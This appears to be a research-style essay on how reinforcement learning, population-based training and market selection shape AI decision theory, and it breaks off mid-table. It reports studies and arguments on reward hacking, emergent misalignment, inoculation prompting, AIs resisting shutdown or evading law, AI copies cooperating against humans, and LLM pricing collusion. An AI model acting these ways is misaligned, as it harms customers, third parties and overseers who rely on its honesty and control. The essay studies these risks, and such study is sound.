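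Under FDT, the best policy is different for a model that cares about the points. In the +2 games, copies should always cooperate. In the +10 games, copies that cooperate with probability p earn 9p − 8p² each. This is highest at p = 9/16, so the best shared policy is to defect 44% of the time, which earns about 2.5. Always defecting earns 0 in both versions. On this reading, some of the defection that training reinforced in half of the prompts is correct under FDT, but the policy towards which training pushed Kimi is not.

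EDT doesn't always recommend cooperation either. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* points out that what EDT recommends depends on what a model believes about its own tendencies. Suppose a model thinks its probability of cooperating is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. If it cooperates, it should expect its copy to cooperate with probability 2/3, and if it defects, with probability 1/3. Cooperating is then worth 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 in the +2 games and defecting is worth 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so EDT recommends defecting. EDT recommends cooperating if the model is sure that it either always cooperates or always defects. Kimi's defection in the games is therefore weak evidence of CDT, and what it said outside the games is stronger evidence.

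Kimi's changed answers to the 7 questions about predictors favour the idea that it learned to reason more as CDT prescribes, at least when nothing in the question reminds it of the opposing arguments. Learning only to defect should not have changed its views on predictors. A general turn towards selfishness could explain some of the changed answers in games with several parties, but it does not easily explain those about predictors, because taking both boxes harms nobody.

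A third possibility is that Kimi learned what the grader rewards. After learning from 36,000 graded answers that the dominant option scores well, it might give CDT answers on a questionnaire because it expects the same kind of grading. According to the post, Alex Mallen argued in 2026 that models that seek reward will probably behave as CDT recommends. One commenter doubted that such tests measure a model's own preferences at all. On this view, a model gives the answers it expects users to want, and anyone who brings up FDT probably favors it. That would explain why mentioning LessWrong weakened Kimi's new views.

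The experiment can't separate these explanations, but some additions could. One commenter suggested telling Kimi exactly how the program computes the reward. Researchers could also train a second copy of Kimi to defect against strangers with the same payoffs. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend defecting against an unrelated player, so if that copy moved towards CDT as much as the first did, learning to defect would be enough to explain the change.

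### How far narrow training spreads

Other experiments have found that training on one game changes behaviour elsewhere. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025) used reinforcement learning to maximise a model's payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect. They then gave it the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum with another, a test of how it weighs its own payoff against other people's, and a questionnaire on narcissism. It was consistently more selfish and individualistic than before training. The opponent was not a copy, so the three decision theories need not disagree about how to play. The result shows that training a model to defect can make it more selfish in other settings without changing its decision theory.

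Betley, Warncke and colleagues studied a more extreme case in a paper in *Nature*. They trained models on examples of insecure code, and some of the models then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. Training on examples differs from reinforcement learning, which strengthens things the model already does. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat on its tasks through reinforcement learning alone. It sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments, but its character did not otherwise change much. Kimi's shift on abstract questions is broader, perhaps because Kimi wrote out an argument for defecting in thousands of reinforced answers, and that argument applies to many other problems.

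*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) is the closest parallel to Kimi's training games. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves in three repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they labelled the options A and B so that the models could not simply recall the game. All the models initially scored above the payoff for mutual defection, but drifted towards mutual defection during training. In a game about dividing coins, the players' private hands determine who values the coins more, and the players exchange messages before claiming coins. The trained models reported their hands honestly and then claimed all the coins.

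These results make it less likely that defection depends on something peculiar to Kimi. They are weak evidence about decision theory, though, because the players meet repeatedly. CDT can recommend cooperating when defecting would lose the other player's cooperation in later rounds, so a model may defect because it has failed to learn about retaliation. Piche and colleagues also measured only how the models played, not what they thought of the decision theories.

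### From this experiment to ordinary training

The researchers describe their result as a demonstration that the effect is possible. They think developers are very unlikely to train a commercial model on games that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly. In more general multi-agent training, the pressure towards CDT reasoning may be much weaker and noisier, although developers may do far more of it. The researchers chose the games and the grading to make the effect as easy as possible to observe, and they have no good estimate of its size in production. They also think developers might easily override the effect by training for the attitudes they want.

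One commenter argued that if ordinary training contained much of this pressure, newer models should favour CDT more, but on DTBench more capable models favour it less. One of DTBench's developers replied that this trend is probably evidence that companies are not yet doing much of the relevant kind of training. Companies may also give the same reward to all instances of a model working together on a task. An instance then gains nothing by undermining the others, so training no longer favours defection.

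### Ways to prevent the shift

Piche and colleagues tested a shared reward, the sum of both players' payoffs. In the coin game, the resulting models earned the maximum when they played each other, but defectors easily exploited them.

An algorithm called Advantage Alignment avoided this. It credits an act with the other player's gain as well, multiplied by how well the agent itself has done so far in the game, so it rewards helping the other player only when the agent has done well. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models learned tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move. They cooperated with each other and lost only the first round to a defector. A new model trained against one of them in the coin game also learned to cooperate. But the extra credit depends on earlier rounds, so it is zero in a one-round game like Kimi's, and the algorithm would teach defection as before.

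The researchers propose several untested defences for Kimi's games. One is to instruct or train the model to choose the policy that it would selfishly want all its instances in the same situation to adopt, and then follow it. They say that such a model would always cooperate in their games, so training would have no defecting answers to reinforce. That is true of the +2 games, but in the +10 games the model would have to defect 44% of the time. The researchers discuss this difficulty for a payoff of +4, where the best shared policy is to cooperate 75% of the time. Unless the model can randomise reliably, training would push its rate of cooperation down until it always defected. They propose giving the model a tool that supplies random numbers. If the model always acts on the number it gets, it never deviates from the policy, so training has no deviations to reinforce.

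Whether a model that nearly always cooperates would learn to defect depends on how rarely it already defects. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), small models trained on a puzzle did not discover a useful change of course through reinforcement learning if it had been rare in their earlier training, and it became rarer still. A model that almost never defects might be protected in the same way. But if it defected once in a thousand answers, a run as long as Kimi's would still produce about 36 defecting answers, each with a grade far above its group's average.

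Another proposal is inoculation prompting, in which developers instruct the model during training to do the unwanted thing. They hope the model will associate the behaviour with the instruction and stop when the instruction is removed. For Kimi, the instruction would be to reason according to CDT. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Anthropic has described using the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but cites evidence that it gives only partial protection against models that learn to cheat for reward.

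The technique may work best when the instruction is strong. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier work showing that prompts protect better when they elicit more of the unwanted behaviour, and reports that its own prompts often failed to elicit it, perhaps because the models refused. The strength of the instruction matters for Kimi because one that made it defect in all 16 answers would leave no differences for training to reinforce. An instruction that worked only some of the time would produce the mixed group that the grading needs to teach defection. The researchers mention this danger.

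Including an instruction in every example can also leave a model with no practice at behaving well without one. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that substantially less of the unwanted behaviour remained after training when 5% of the training examples contained neither the instruction nor that behaviour. The training examples there were fixed, so the designers could choose them. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers, so if Kimi played 5% of its games without the instruction, it would sometimes defect in them and training would reinforce the defection.

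## What does selection among whole agents favour?

Reinforcement learning taught Kimi to defect because the program compared answers that faced the same opponents. Developers can instead compare whole agents by training several at once, scoring each one's overall performance, and replacing the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. That score can include what an agent gains through its copies or through a predictor, so selection can favour cooperation where gradient updates favour defection. Whether it does depends mainly on which opponents each agent meets during scoring.

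### Population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the standard method. They wanted to tune hyperparameters, which are settings that designers usually choose before training, such as the size of each gradient step. In one version of their reinforcement learning experiments, the method works as follows:

1. Start between 10 and 80 agents with different weights and hyperparameters, and train each one with ordinary gradient updates.
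2. After some millions of steps, score each agent by its average reward over its last ten episodes.
3. If an agent is in the bottom 20%, overwrite its weights and hyperparameters with those of an agent drawn at random from the top 20%.
4. Multiply each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and continue training.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until training ends, and the developers keep the best agent. On a set of 3D games, a population of 40 agents reached 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for 40 agents trained separately with random hyperparameters.

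The score in step 2 can differ from the quantity that the gradient updates increase, although the two should be related. For example, Jaderberg and colleagues trained translation models in the usual way but selected them by BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. Gradient methods usually can't optimise BLEU directly, but selection only requires a score for each model. BLEU on unseen text rose from 22.30 to 22.65.

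This matters for decision theory because the score depends on the whole policy, including its effect on a predictor. Own-action credit leaves that effect out, so in Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows the policy, gradient updates push every system towards two-boxing. But a program that compared a system that one-boxes 95% of the time with one that one-boxes half the time would copy the first, because it earns almost twice as much.

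Selection gets this right without tracing outcomes to individual decisions. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares it to running a business and learning only whether it went bankrupt. That is one bit of feedback on millions or billions of decisions, too little for any owner to tell which were good. Across many businesses, though, good decisions become more common among the survivors. The paper describes this kind of learning as simple and tied to real outcomes, but very slow and resource-intensive.

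### Cooperating with a past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that adding selection can reverse what a learner does. They were worried about systems that improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by finding better articles or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Designers may rely on the learning algorithm to ignore the second option because it improves the score only later.

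To test this, the team built a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous choice. It cannot see that choice. The rewards are:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | +1/2 |
| Defected last round | −1 | −1/2 |

These are the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma, halved and then reduced by 1/2. Defecting always raises the current round's payoff by 1/2 and lowers the next round's by 1. An agent that cooperates with probability p in every round averages p/2 − 1/2, so always cooperating earns 0 and always defecting earns −1/2.

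The policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting, and a basic policy-gradient method trained it only on the current round's reward. The designers wanted agents to defect, because cooperating is an investment in an agent's own future, which they had meant it to ignore. Without selection, agents almost always learned to defect, which is the result Carlsmith cites. When the team kept the same gradient updates and reward but added population-based training, with large populations and short intervals between selections, agents often cooperated.

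Krueger and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, selection works over a longer period than the gradient updates. The program scored each agent by its reward in the last round of an interval, and an agent that had been cooperating until then was likely to have a cooperative past self. Second, larger populations help because they are more likely to include an unusually cooperative agent, which selection then copies.

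This doesn't explain why agents also cooperated when selection happened after every round. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so cooperators tend to receive higher rewards. Their example has five agents that always cooperate until agent 1 switches to defection. They describe two rounds and say that the cycle then repeats. The table continues their example, assuming that the program replaces one of the lowest scorers after each round and makes no gradient updates.

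| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, +1/2 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | 2 becomes a copy of 1 |
| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, +1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 1 becomes a copy of 2 |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 1 becomes a copy of 3 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 1 becomes a copy of 3 |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | cooperate, 0 | 2 becomes a copy of 3 |
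| 6 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, −1 | cooperate, 0 | 2 becomes a copy of 3 |
| 7 | cooperates, 0 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | none needed |

Defection earns the highest reward for one round and then one of the lowest, so on these assumptions it disappears by round 6. An agent that reasoned as EDT prescribes would use the same correlation, but this program only copies high scorers, and nothing in it reasons about the correlation.

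Two further experiments distinguished between the explanations. In the first, the team replaced population-based training with a second policy-gradient method that maximised total reward over each interval. Agents then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one round, as the time-based explanation predicts. In the second, the team used Q-learning without any selection. The learner took the act with the higher estimate 90% of the time, so its current choice usually matched its previous one. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a starting point that the team had set up for the purpose. From an ordinary start, it always learned to defect. Bell and colleagues' ε-greedy learner, which can keep one-boxing in most rounds, similarly depends on its starting estimates.

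### Taking away the benefit

Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping as a remedy. Each learner normally has its own copy of the environment, but with context swapping, every learner moves to the next copy after each round. When a learner cooperates, the benefit then goes to whichever learner arrives next. This raises a competitor's score instead of its own, so selection no longer favours cooperation.

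Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, except in a population of ten learners with selection after every round, where up to 20% of choices were still cooperative. Context swapping also worked in a second test, in which a learner could make one quantity easier to predict by deliberately mispredicting another.

Context swapping failed in a more realistic setting, a simulated news site. Showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw visited more often. Recommenders trained with selection became accurate sooner, but they also changed their readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster. At equal accuracy above 60%, recommenders trained with selection had changed their readers more than those trained without it. Context swapping made little difference to this. Krueger and colleagues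 think it doesn't suit this setting because the groups of readers become more different, and the best recommendations for one group may be wrong for another.

Later work on the method has studied its performance rather than whether its agents cooperate. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) calls the selection step greedy because it copies whichever agents are doing best at the moment, which can make performance later in training worse than under a good hand-tuned schedule. The prisoner's dilemma against a past self shows how this could affect cooperation. An agent that has just switched to defection has the highest score in the population, so a program that scored it in that round and then waited a long time before scoring again would copy a policy that is about to do badly.

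Language model developers have made little use of population-based training. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applied it to reinforcement learning on puzzles, mathematics, programming and tasks that require tools. The team trained eight copies of a small model at once and compared them with eight separate runs using the same amount of computation. On the puzzles, average accuracy was 77.6% with selection and 75.4% without it. When training started from badly chosen hyperparameters, it was 76.4% with selection and 40.9% without it.

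Part of the gain came from copying weights. On one group of tasks, Xu and colleagues gave eight new runs the hyperparameters that the population had ended with. These runs did better than the original separate runs but worse than the population. If copying weights improves ordinary performance, developers have a reason to do it, and it also lets selection act directly on behaviour. But none of the tasks involved playing against copies, so the results don't show whether selection would make language models more cooperative.

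### Who plays against whom

If developers did score agents on games against one another, the result would depend on how they paired the agents. Suppose each candidate plays the twin prisoner's dilemma only against its own copies. A candidate that cooperates with probability p then earns p, so the candidate that cooperates most has the most copies in the next generation.

Suppose candidates meet at random in a large population that cooperates at an average rate Q. A candidate with cooperation rate p earns 2Q − p. Cooperators and defectors meet the same opponents, so a defector always earns 1 more than a cooperator. As defectors replace cooperators, Q and everyone's scores fall until all the candidates defect and earn 0. The program also graded Kimi's answers this way.

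Cooperation can survive random meetings if candidates recognise their own copies. A recogniser, which cooperates with its copies and defects against everyone else, earns 1 against a copy and 0 against a defector, while a defector earns 0 against everyone. If recognisers make up a share f of the population and the rest defect, recognisers average f and defectors average 0, so recognisers do better than defectors however rare they are, as long as they sometimes meet each other.

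| How candidates meet | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn |
|---|---|---|
| Each meets only its own copies | 1 | 0 |
| At random, 90% cooperate | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| At random, 50% cooperate | 0 | 1 |
| At random, 10% cooperate | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| At random, half are recognisers and half defect | 0.5 | 0 |

Real pairings may fall between these cases. If a candidate meets its own copy with probability r and otherwise a random member of the population, a cooperator's score minus a defector's is r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1. Selection therefore favours cooperation when r is above 1/2, the same threshold as for training with shared credit against a partly similar player.

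Gradient updates also continue between selections. If they use own-action credit, every candidate cooperates a little less by the time the program scores it. When candidates play their own copies, selection then favours those whose cooperation has fallen least. These may be the ones with the smallest gradient steps, so the program could select for slow learning as well as for cooperation.

These scores depend only on what candidates do. When each meets only its own copies, an agent that always cooperates does as well as one that follows EDT or FDT, and only an agent that follows CDT does worse. When agents meet at random, selection can also penalise an agent that chooses correctly by its own theory. Suppose 80% of the population follows FDT, the rest always defect, and nobody can tell which kind of opponent they face. If the FDT agents all cooperate, each earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and if they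 all defect, each earns 0. They therefore cooperate, but a defector earns 1.6 and leaves more copies. Once the FDT agents fall below half of the population, cooperating would earn them less than 0, so they also defect. Everyone then earns 0, and selection no longer favours the defectors over the FDT agents.

### A simulation with FDT agents

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated evolution among FDT agents, agents that defect, as CDT recommends, and agents that always cooperate. Each agent receives a signal about its opponent's type, but the signal can be wrong. Two agents get 7 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. These are the twin payoffs multiplied by 3, with 4 added, so the three decision theories recommend the same choices as before.

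In the first round, FDT agents averaged 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. The payoffs would give these scores if the three types were equally common, the signal gave the right type 90% of the time, and FDT agents cooperated only with opponents that appeared to be FDT agents. With a perfect signal, the scores would be 7, 6 and 3. The FDT agents did best because they cooperated with one another and, like the defectors, exploited the cooperators.

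In Topper's simulation, FDT agents had an advantage only when the signal's accuracy was above about 0.65. The payoffs imply a threshold of 2/3 in the first round, if errors are split evenly between the other two types. As the cooperators die out, FDT agents make up more of the population and meet each other more often, so a slightly less accurate signal is then enough.

For the same reason, FDT agents can have trouble getting started. Suppose the signal again identifies the right type 90% of the time and makes a defector look like an FDT agent 5% of the time. In a population of only FDT agents and defectors, FDT agents do better than defectors only if they make up more than about 6% of it. Below that, they lose more from cooperating with defectors by mistake than they gain from the few other FDT agents they meet. A single FDT mutant among a thousand defectors would therefore probably die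 out. Defectors that learned to give off the FDT signal would be a bigger problem, because every FDT agent would then cooperate with them.

The simulation did not include EDT agents. When the LessWrong user the gears to ascension (2023) posted about it in *Found Paper*, one commenter objected that it compared FDT only with CDT, which he considered obviously inferior. Topper's abstract describes CDT as the current standard and as widely thought superior to EDT. Philosophers may hold that view, but it is not a reason to expect EDT to do badly in this game.

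The objection is correct about what the results show. An EDT agent that receives a reliable signal that its opponent is of its own type would also cooperate, and it would defect against other types. If the signal treated EDT and FDT agents as one type, they would behave identically and earn the same scores. If it distinguished them and each type defected against the other, the more common type would usually win because its members would meet their own kind more often. The simulation therefore supports cooperating with one's own kind, which an agent following a fixed rule could also do without using any decision theory.

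### Where selection would favour one theory

Selection would separate EDT from FDT only if the agents faced problems in which the two theories recommend different acts. One is the termite letter, where a learner that repeats what has worked before learns to pay the $1,000. Selection among whole policies favours refusing, because paying doesn't prevent termites. If termites strike in 10% of rounds, an agent that pays whenever it gets the letter loses on average $900 more per round than one that always refuses.

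The difference is small compared with the effect of luck, because a single case of termites costs $1,000,000. If each agent faced its own random series of houses, the program would need more than 200,000 rounds per agent before the expected gap of $900 matched the typical gap due to chance. Scoring both agents on the same houses would largely avoid this problem. A gradient update doesn't have this problem, but it teaches the agent to pay.

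The difference is larger in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor pays $10 on heads only to an agent that would pay $1 on tails. An agent that would pay earns $4.50 more per round on average, but gradient updates teach it to refuse, even with whole-episode credit. Selection acts on the total payoff over all rounds, so it favours the agent that pays, as long as the predictor examines that agent rather than an average of the population.

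Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion described a similar case. A transparent box contains either $1 or $100, and the agent may take the money or leave it. A predictor puts in $100 with 99% probability if it expects that the agent would leave $1 on seeing it, and otherwise puts in $1 with 99% probability. An EDT agent takes whatever it sees and averages $1.99. An FDT agent leaves $1 but takes $100, and averages $99.

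The commenter who had objected to the simulation replied that an agent that sees $1 does better to take it, and that the comparison should start from what the agent already knows. In a selection process, the designers set the starting point when they choose which rounds to count. If they count every round from before the predictor fills the box, selection favours the agent that leaves the $1. If they count only rounds that begin with $1 already in the box, the agent that takes it earns $1 more and has more copies in the next generation.

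## How do AI training and markets differ from natural selection, and what would markets favour?

Population-based training resembles natural selection because it copies the agents that score best. People often describe competition between AI products as evolution too. Natural selection has produced much cooperation between relatives, which might suggest that training and markets will produce cooperation between copies. The table compares the four processes on the points that affect whether they favour such cooperation.

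| | What varies | Is the variation blind? | What counts as success | What gets copied | Do copies meet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes | Yes, it comes from mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Surviving offspring; nobody sets the standard | Genes, about half from each parent in sexual species | Often partial copies, because relatives live together |
| Gradient training | A model's answers, then its weights | Answers vary at random, but the gradient directs each change in the weights | The reward for each answer, which developers define | The updated weights, in every instance | Only if developers train the model against itself |
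| Population-based training | The weights and hyperparameters of whole agents | Partly: hyperparameters change at random, weights do not | An agent's average score, which developers define | Whole agents, exactly | Only if developers pair them |
| Markets | Models, instructions and products | Mostly not: engineers plan changes and borrow from rivals | Profit and satisfaction for customers, revenue for providers | Popular models, exactly | Often, if many customers use one model |

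Biologists explain much of the help between relatives by kin selection. Under W. D. Hamilton's rule, selection favours an act that lowers the actor's fitness by C and raises a relative's by B if r × B is greater than C, where r is how closely the two are related. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other does, so the rule favours cooperation when r is above 1/2. Identical twins, with an r of 1, are above this threshold, full siblings are exactly at it, and first cousins, at 1/8, are below it. The same threshold applies to candidates that meet their own copy with probability r, since in both cases r measures how often the benefit goes to a carrier of the same trait.

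Kin selection favours a disposition to help relatives, which an animal can have without reasoning about its choices. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* points out that when an animal does reason, evolution plays no role during the decision, because the brain that evolution produced uses faster ways of learning and planning. Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem even though natural selection shaped all their brains, so selection evidently did not settle the question for people, who rarely met exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors.

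A gene for helping relatives spreads because some of those relatives already carry it, so its success reflects what happens when both sides help. Training that credits a model only for the effects of its own actions, as Kimi's did, leaves out the effects of its copies' actions. Population-based training can include them if developers let copies interact.

In markets, variation is mostly planned, so change can happen in large steps. Gradient training can get stuck at two-boxing when every small step towards one-boxing loses money, whereas an engineer who understands the problem could build a system that one-boxes. Markets also differ from natural selection in how accurately traits are copied. According to *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, companies vary and go bankrupt, but they hardly evolve, because a successful company cannot clone itself and its spin-offs may be nothing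 like it. Software can be copied exactly, so a company that delegates pricing to a model can reproduce its way of pricing perfectly, and so can every other customer of the same provider.

### Hendrycks's argument and the domestication reply

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three because there will be many different systems, developers will base new ones on old ones, and people will use more copies of the systems that work best.

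He then argues that the variants that spread fastest will have undesirable traits. One company might instruct its AI never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one might only tell its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies will copy it. Systems that are hard to switch off, or that persuade their owners to rely on them, will also last longer. Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish whenever it helps a system's information spread at others' expense, even if the system doesn't intend to do so.

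Several mechanisms make animals and people cooperate, but Hendrycks doubts that they would protect people from AI systems. Reciprocity works only while people have something to offer in return. Kin selection would lead AI systems to favour each other over people, who are more closely related to cows than to any AI, and AI-only groups would eventually do better than groups that include people. He therefore expects AI systems to cooperate with one another and compete with people. In an appendix, he counts altruism between similar AIs as a form of selfishness. A worker bee that dies defending its hive acts altruistically as an individual, but its death helps its genes to spread.

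In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses two meanings of natural selection. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction, yet it has produced many meek and obedient dogs, because breeders decide which dogs reproduce. Only blind selection, in which nobody makes that decision, tends to produce selfishness. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop, copy and withdraw. They add that domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since an army might want lethal AI systems just as some breeders want vicious dogs.

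Hendrycks had anticipated part of this reply. He argues that people who select AI systems under competitive pressure mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, so it matters little whether the selection is artificial or natural. Boudry and Friederich answer that the effect of competition depends on what buyers want. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. They do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could evolve the drives he fears if they "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

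Airline passengers have a strong reason to care about a plane's safety because they are on it. When an AI agent exploits somebody else's agent, the loss falls on a person who had no say in choosing the exploiting agent. Buyers' preferences therefore protect people much less from exploitation than from unsafe planes, even if people keep full control over which agents get copied.

### Selfish goals and decision theories

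Selfishness concerns which outcomes an agent promotes, while a decision theory concerns how it works out which act will promote them. The two are independent, as the twin prisoner's dilemma shows:

| What the agent cares about | Against a copy, under CDT | Against a copy, under EDT or FDT | Against a stranger, under any of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own payoff | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
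| Both payoffs equally | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Most of Hendrycks's premises concern only goals. An agent can seek power, resist being switched off or accept weak constraints whether it follows CDT or EDT. His expectation that AIs will favour their own kind seems more relevant to decision theory because it predicts cooperation between copies. But kin selection can produce this cooperation by making agents care about their relatives. This puts them in the lower row, where CDT also recommends cooperating. His expectation also requires the score to include what an agent's copies gain.

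Two other premises do bear on decision theory. One is that successful systems will be copied. This matters because CDT disagrees with its rivals about the prisoner's dilemma only when an agent plays against something similar to itself. Hendrycks notes, however, that a successful agent might create variants of itself instead of clones, since rivals could exploit a weakness that all clones share. The less alike these variants are, the weaker the argument for cooperating with them under EDT and FDT.

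Boudry and Friederich disagree with him on the other premise, which concerns who selects and by what standard. Breeders can see which dogs bite, and developers could likewise test how a model treats its copies and keep only the models that cooperate. But customers usually see only what an agent earned for them, not how it would treat its copy.

### What customers and providers select

Suppose sellers' agents meet at random and each customer keeps whichever agent earns him the most. His choice doesn't change the other agents, so the market favours defection, as random matching does in population-based training.

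A customer can also change an agent's behaviour without changing the model. Suppose two customers use the same model, and each earns 1 if their agents cooperate. If one customer instructs his agent to exploit the other agent, he earns 2 and the other customer loses 1. The instruction weakens the correlation between the agents, even though their weights are identical. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* notes that two agents are exact copies only if they share the model, the rounding of its weights, the surrounding software and the prompt, which is rare in practice.

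A provider that adds up results over all its customers has the opposite incentive. If 1,000 customers meet in pairs and all their agents cooperate, they earn 1,000 in total. If one agent defects, its customer earns 1 more and the other customer in the pair earns 2 less, so the total falls to 999. If every agent defects, the total is 0. A provider that charges a share of its customers' earnings would therefore want its agents to cooperate with one another.

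A provider usually serves only part of a market, so agents that cooperate with everyone benefit its customers only if more than half of the agents' deals are with one another. Agents that recognise one another and defect against outsiders avoid this limit. They also help the provider keep its customers. A customer who switches to a defecting rival product earns 2 from each deal with a cooperating agent that can't recognise the rival, but 0 from an agent that recognises it and defects.

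A provider can also select defection by mistake. Companies often test a new version of a product by giving it to a random half of their customers. Suppose one version cooperates, the other defects, and they meet at random. Customers with the cooperating version earn 0 on average and those with the defecting version earn 1, so the company would give everybody the defecting version, and everybody would then earn 0. The company could avoid this mistake by giving each version to a separate market, such as a whole city, where it meets only itself. Training on customers' ratings has the same flaw if customers rate an agent by what it earned for them.

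Many deals instead divide a fixed gain between buyer and seller. Suppose a buyer values a bicycle at $100 and the seller would accept as little as $60. Any price in between splits the same $40. A provider whose agents represent both sides gains nothing from a higher or lower price and loses only if the deal falls through. The buyer and seller each want an agent that bargains hard, but if both agents do, they may not agree. Provider-level selection here favours agents that reach agreement, and agents with any decision theory can do that.

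### Promises and threats

A market also includes agents that others can test, inspect or predict. Suppose a seller's agent ships goods before payment, but only if it predicts that the buyer's agent will pay afterwards. The goods are worth $100 to the buyer and cost $80. If the predictions are 95% accurate, a buyer's agent that always pays receives the goods 95% of the time and gains $20 each time, or $19 on average. One that never pays receives them 5% of the time and gains $100 each time, or $5 on average. Paying is the better policy when the accuracy is above about 83%.

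Threats work the other way round. Suppose a blackmailer can do $100 of damage and demands $30, but makes the threat only if it predicts that the victim's agent will pay. At 95% accuracy, an agent that always pays loses $28.50 on average. An agent that always refuses loses $5, even if the blackmailer carries out every threat. Refusing is better when accuracy is above about 77%.

Once the goods have arrived, CDT and ordinary EDT both recommend keeping the $80 if nobody else will find out. Once a threat has arrived, both recommend paying $30 to avoid losing $100. An updateless agent pays for the goods and refuses the threat, because those were the best policies before either event. Customers who compare year-end balances would favour the updateless agent, since those balances also reflect goods that never arrived and threats that nobody made. Customers who review only completed deliveries would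 favour the agent that keeps the money.

However, agents selected by their yearly balance can do well without updateless reasoning. An agent that follows CDT also keeps a promise if breaking it would lose it enough future business, or if a contract makes breaking it expensive. A simple rule to keep promises and ignore threats works too.

But when many customers use the same model, a seller that can't see an agent's instructions may predict its behaviour from the model's general record. A customer then gains $80 by telling his copy to break a promise, while the damage to the model's reputation falls on everyone who uses it. The provider therefore has a reason to make it hard for customers to override promise-keeping.

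### Prices set by language models

Much of the evidence on how language models behave in competition comes from pricing experiments. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents based on GPT-4 in a simulated market for 300 rounds. Both agents set their prices at the same time each round, and customers split between them according to the prices. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and could write notes for its next round. Each agent's prompt was to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating with the rival.

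The benchmark is the competitive price, at which neither seller could gain in a single round by changing only its own price. Charging it corresponds to joint defection in a prisoner's dilemma. Prices and profits were above the competitive level in both versions of the experiment. When the prompt repeated the goal of long-run profit, total profits came close to what a single owner of both firms would earn. When the prompt instead mentioned that lower prices usually bring more sales, prices and profits were lower.

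To find out why, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' notes for sentences about price wars. They found 239 among more than 88,000, and 221 of these were closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. The team then reset the simulation to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents set substantially higher prices than they had without that sentence, so concern about price wars was part of the cause. The agents also tended to cut prices after a rival did and raise them after a rival did, though this response faded over several rounds. In a later test, GPT-5.2 also reached high prices.

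These results don't isolate a decision theory, because CDT can recommend high prices in a repeated market. Suppose two sellers play the twin prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each defects for good after the other's first defection. Cooperating earns 1 in every round, while defecting earns 2 once and 0 afterwards. If a seller values each round at δ times the one before, cooperation is worth 1/(1 − δ), which is more than 2 when δ is above 1/2. A CDT agent with δ above 1/2 will therefore cooperate even if its rival isn't a copy. Fish and colleagues also didn't tell the agents that their rival was a computer program, let alone the same model, so the agents had little basis for reasoning about copies.

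Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied how similar the agents were. Their agents used the open model DeepSeek-R1, and the prompts told them to maximise profit over either a long or a short period. They measured how far prices rose above the competitive level:

| Sellers | Price increase |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
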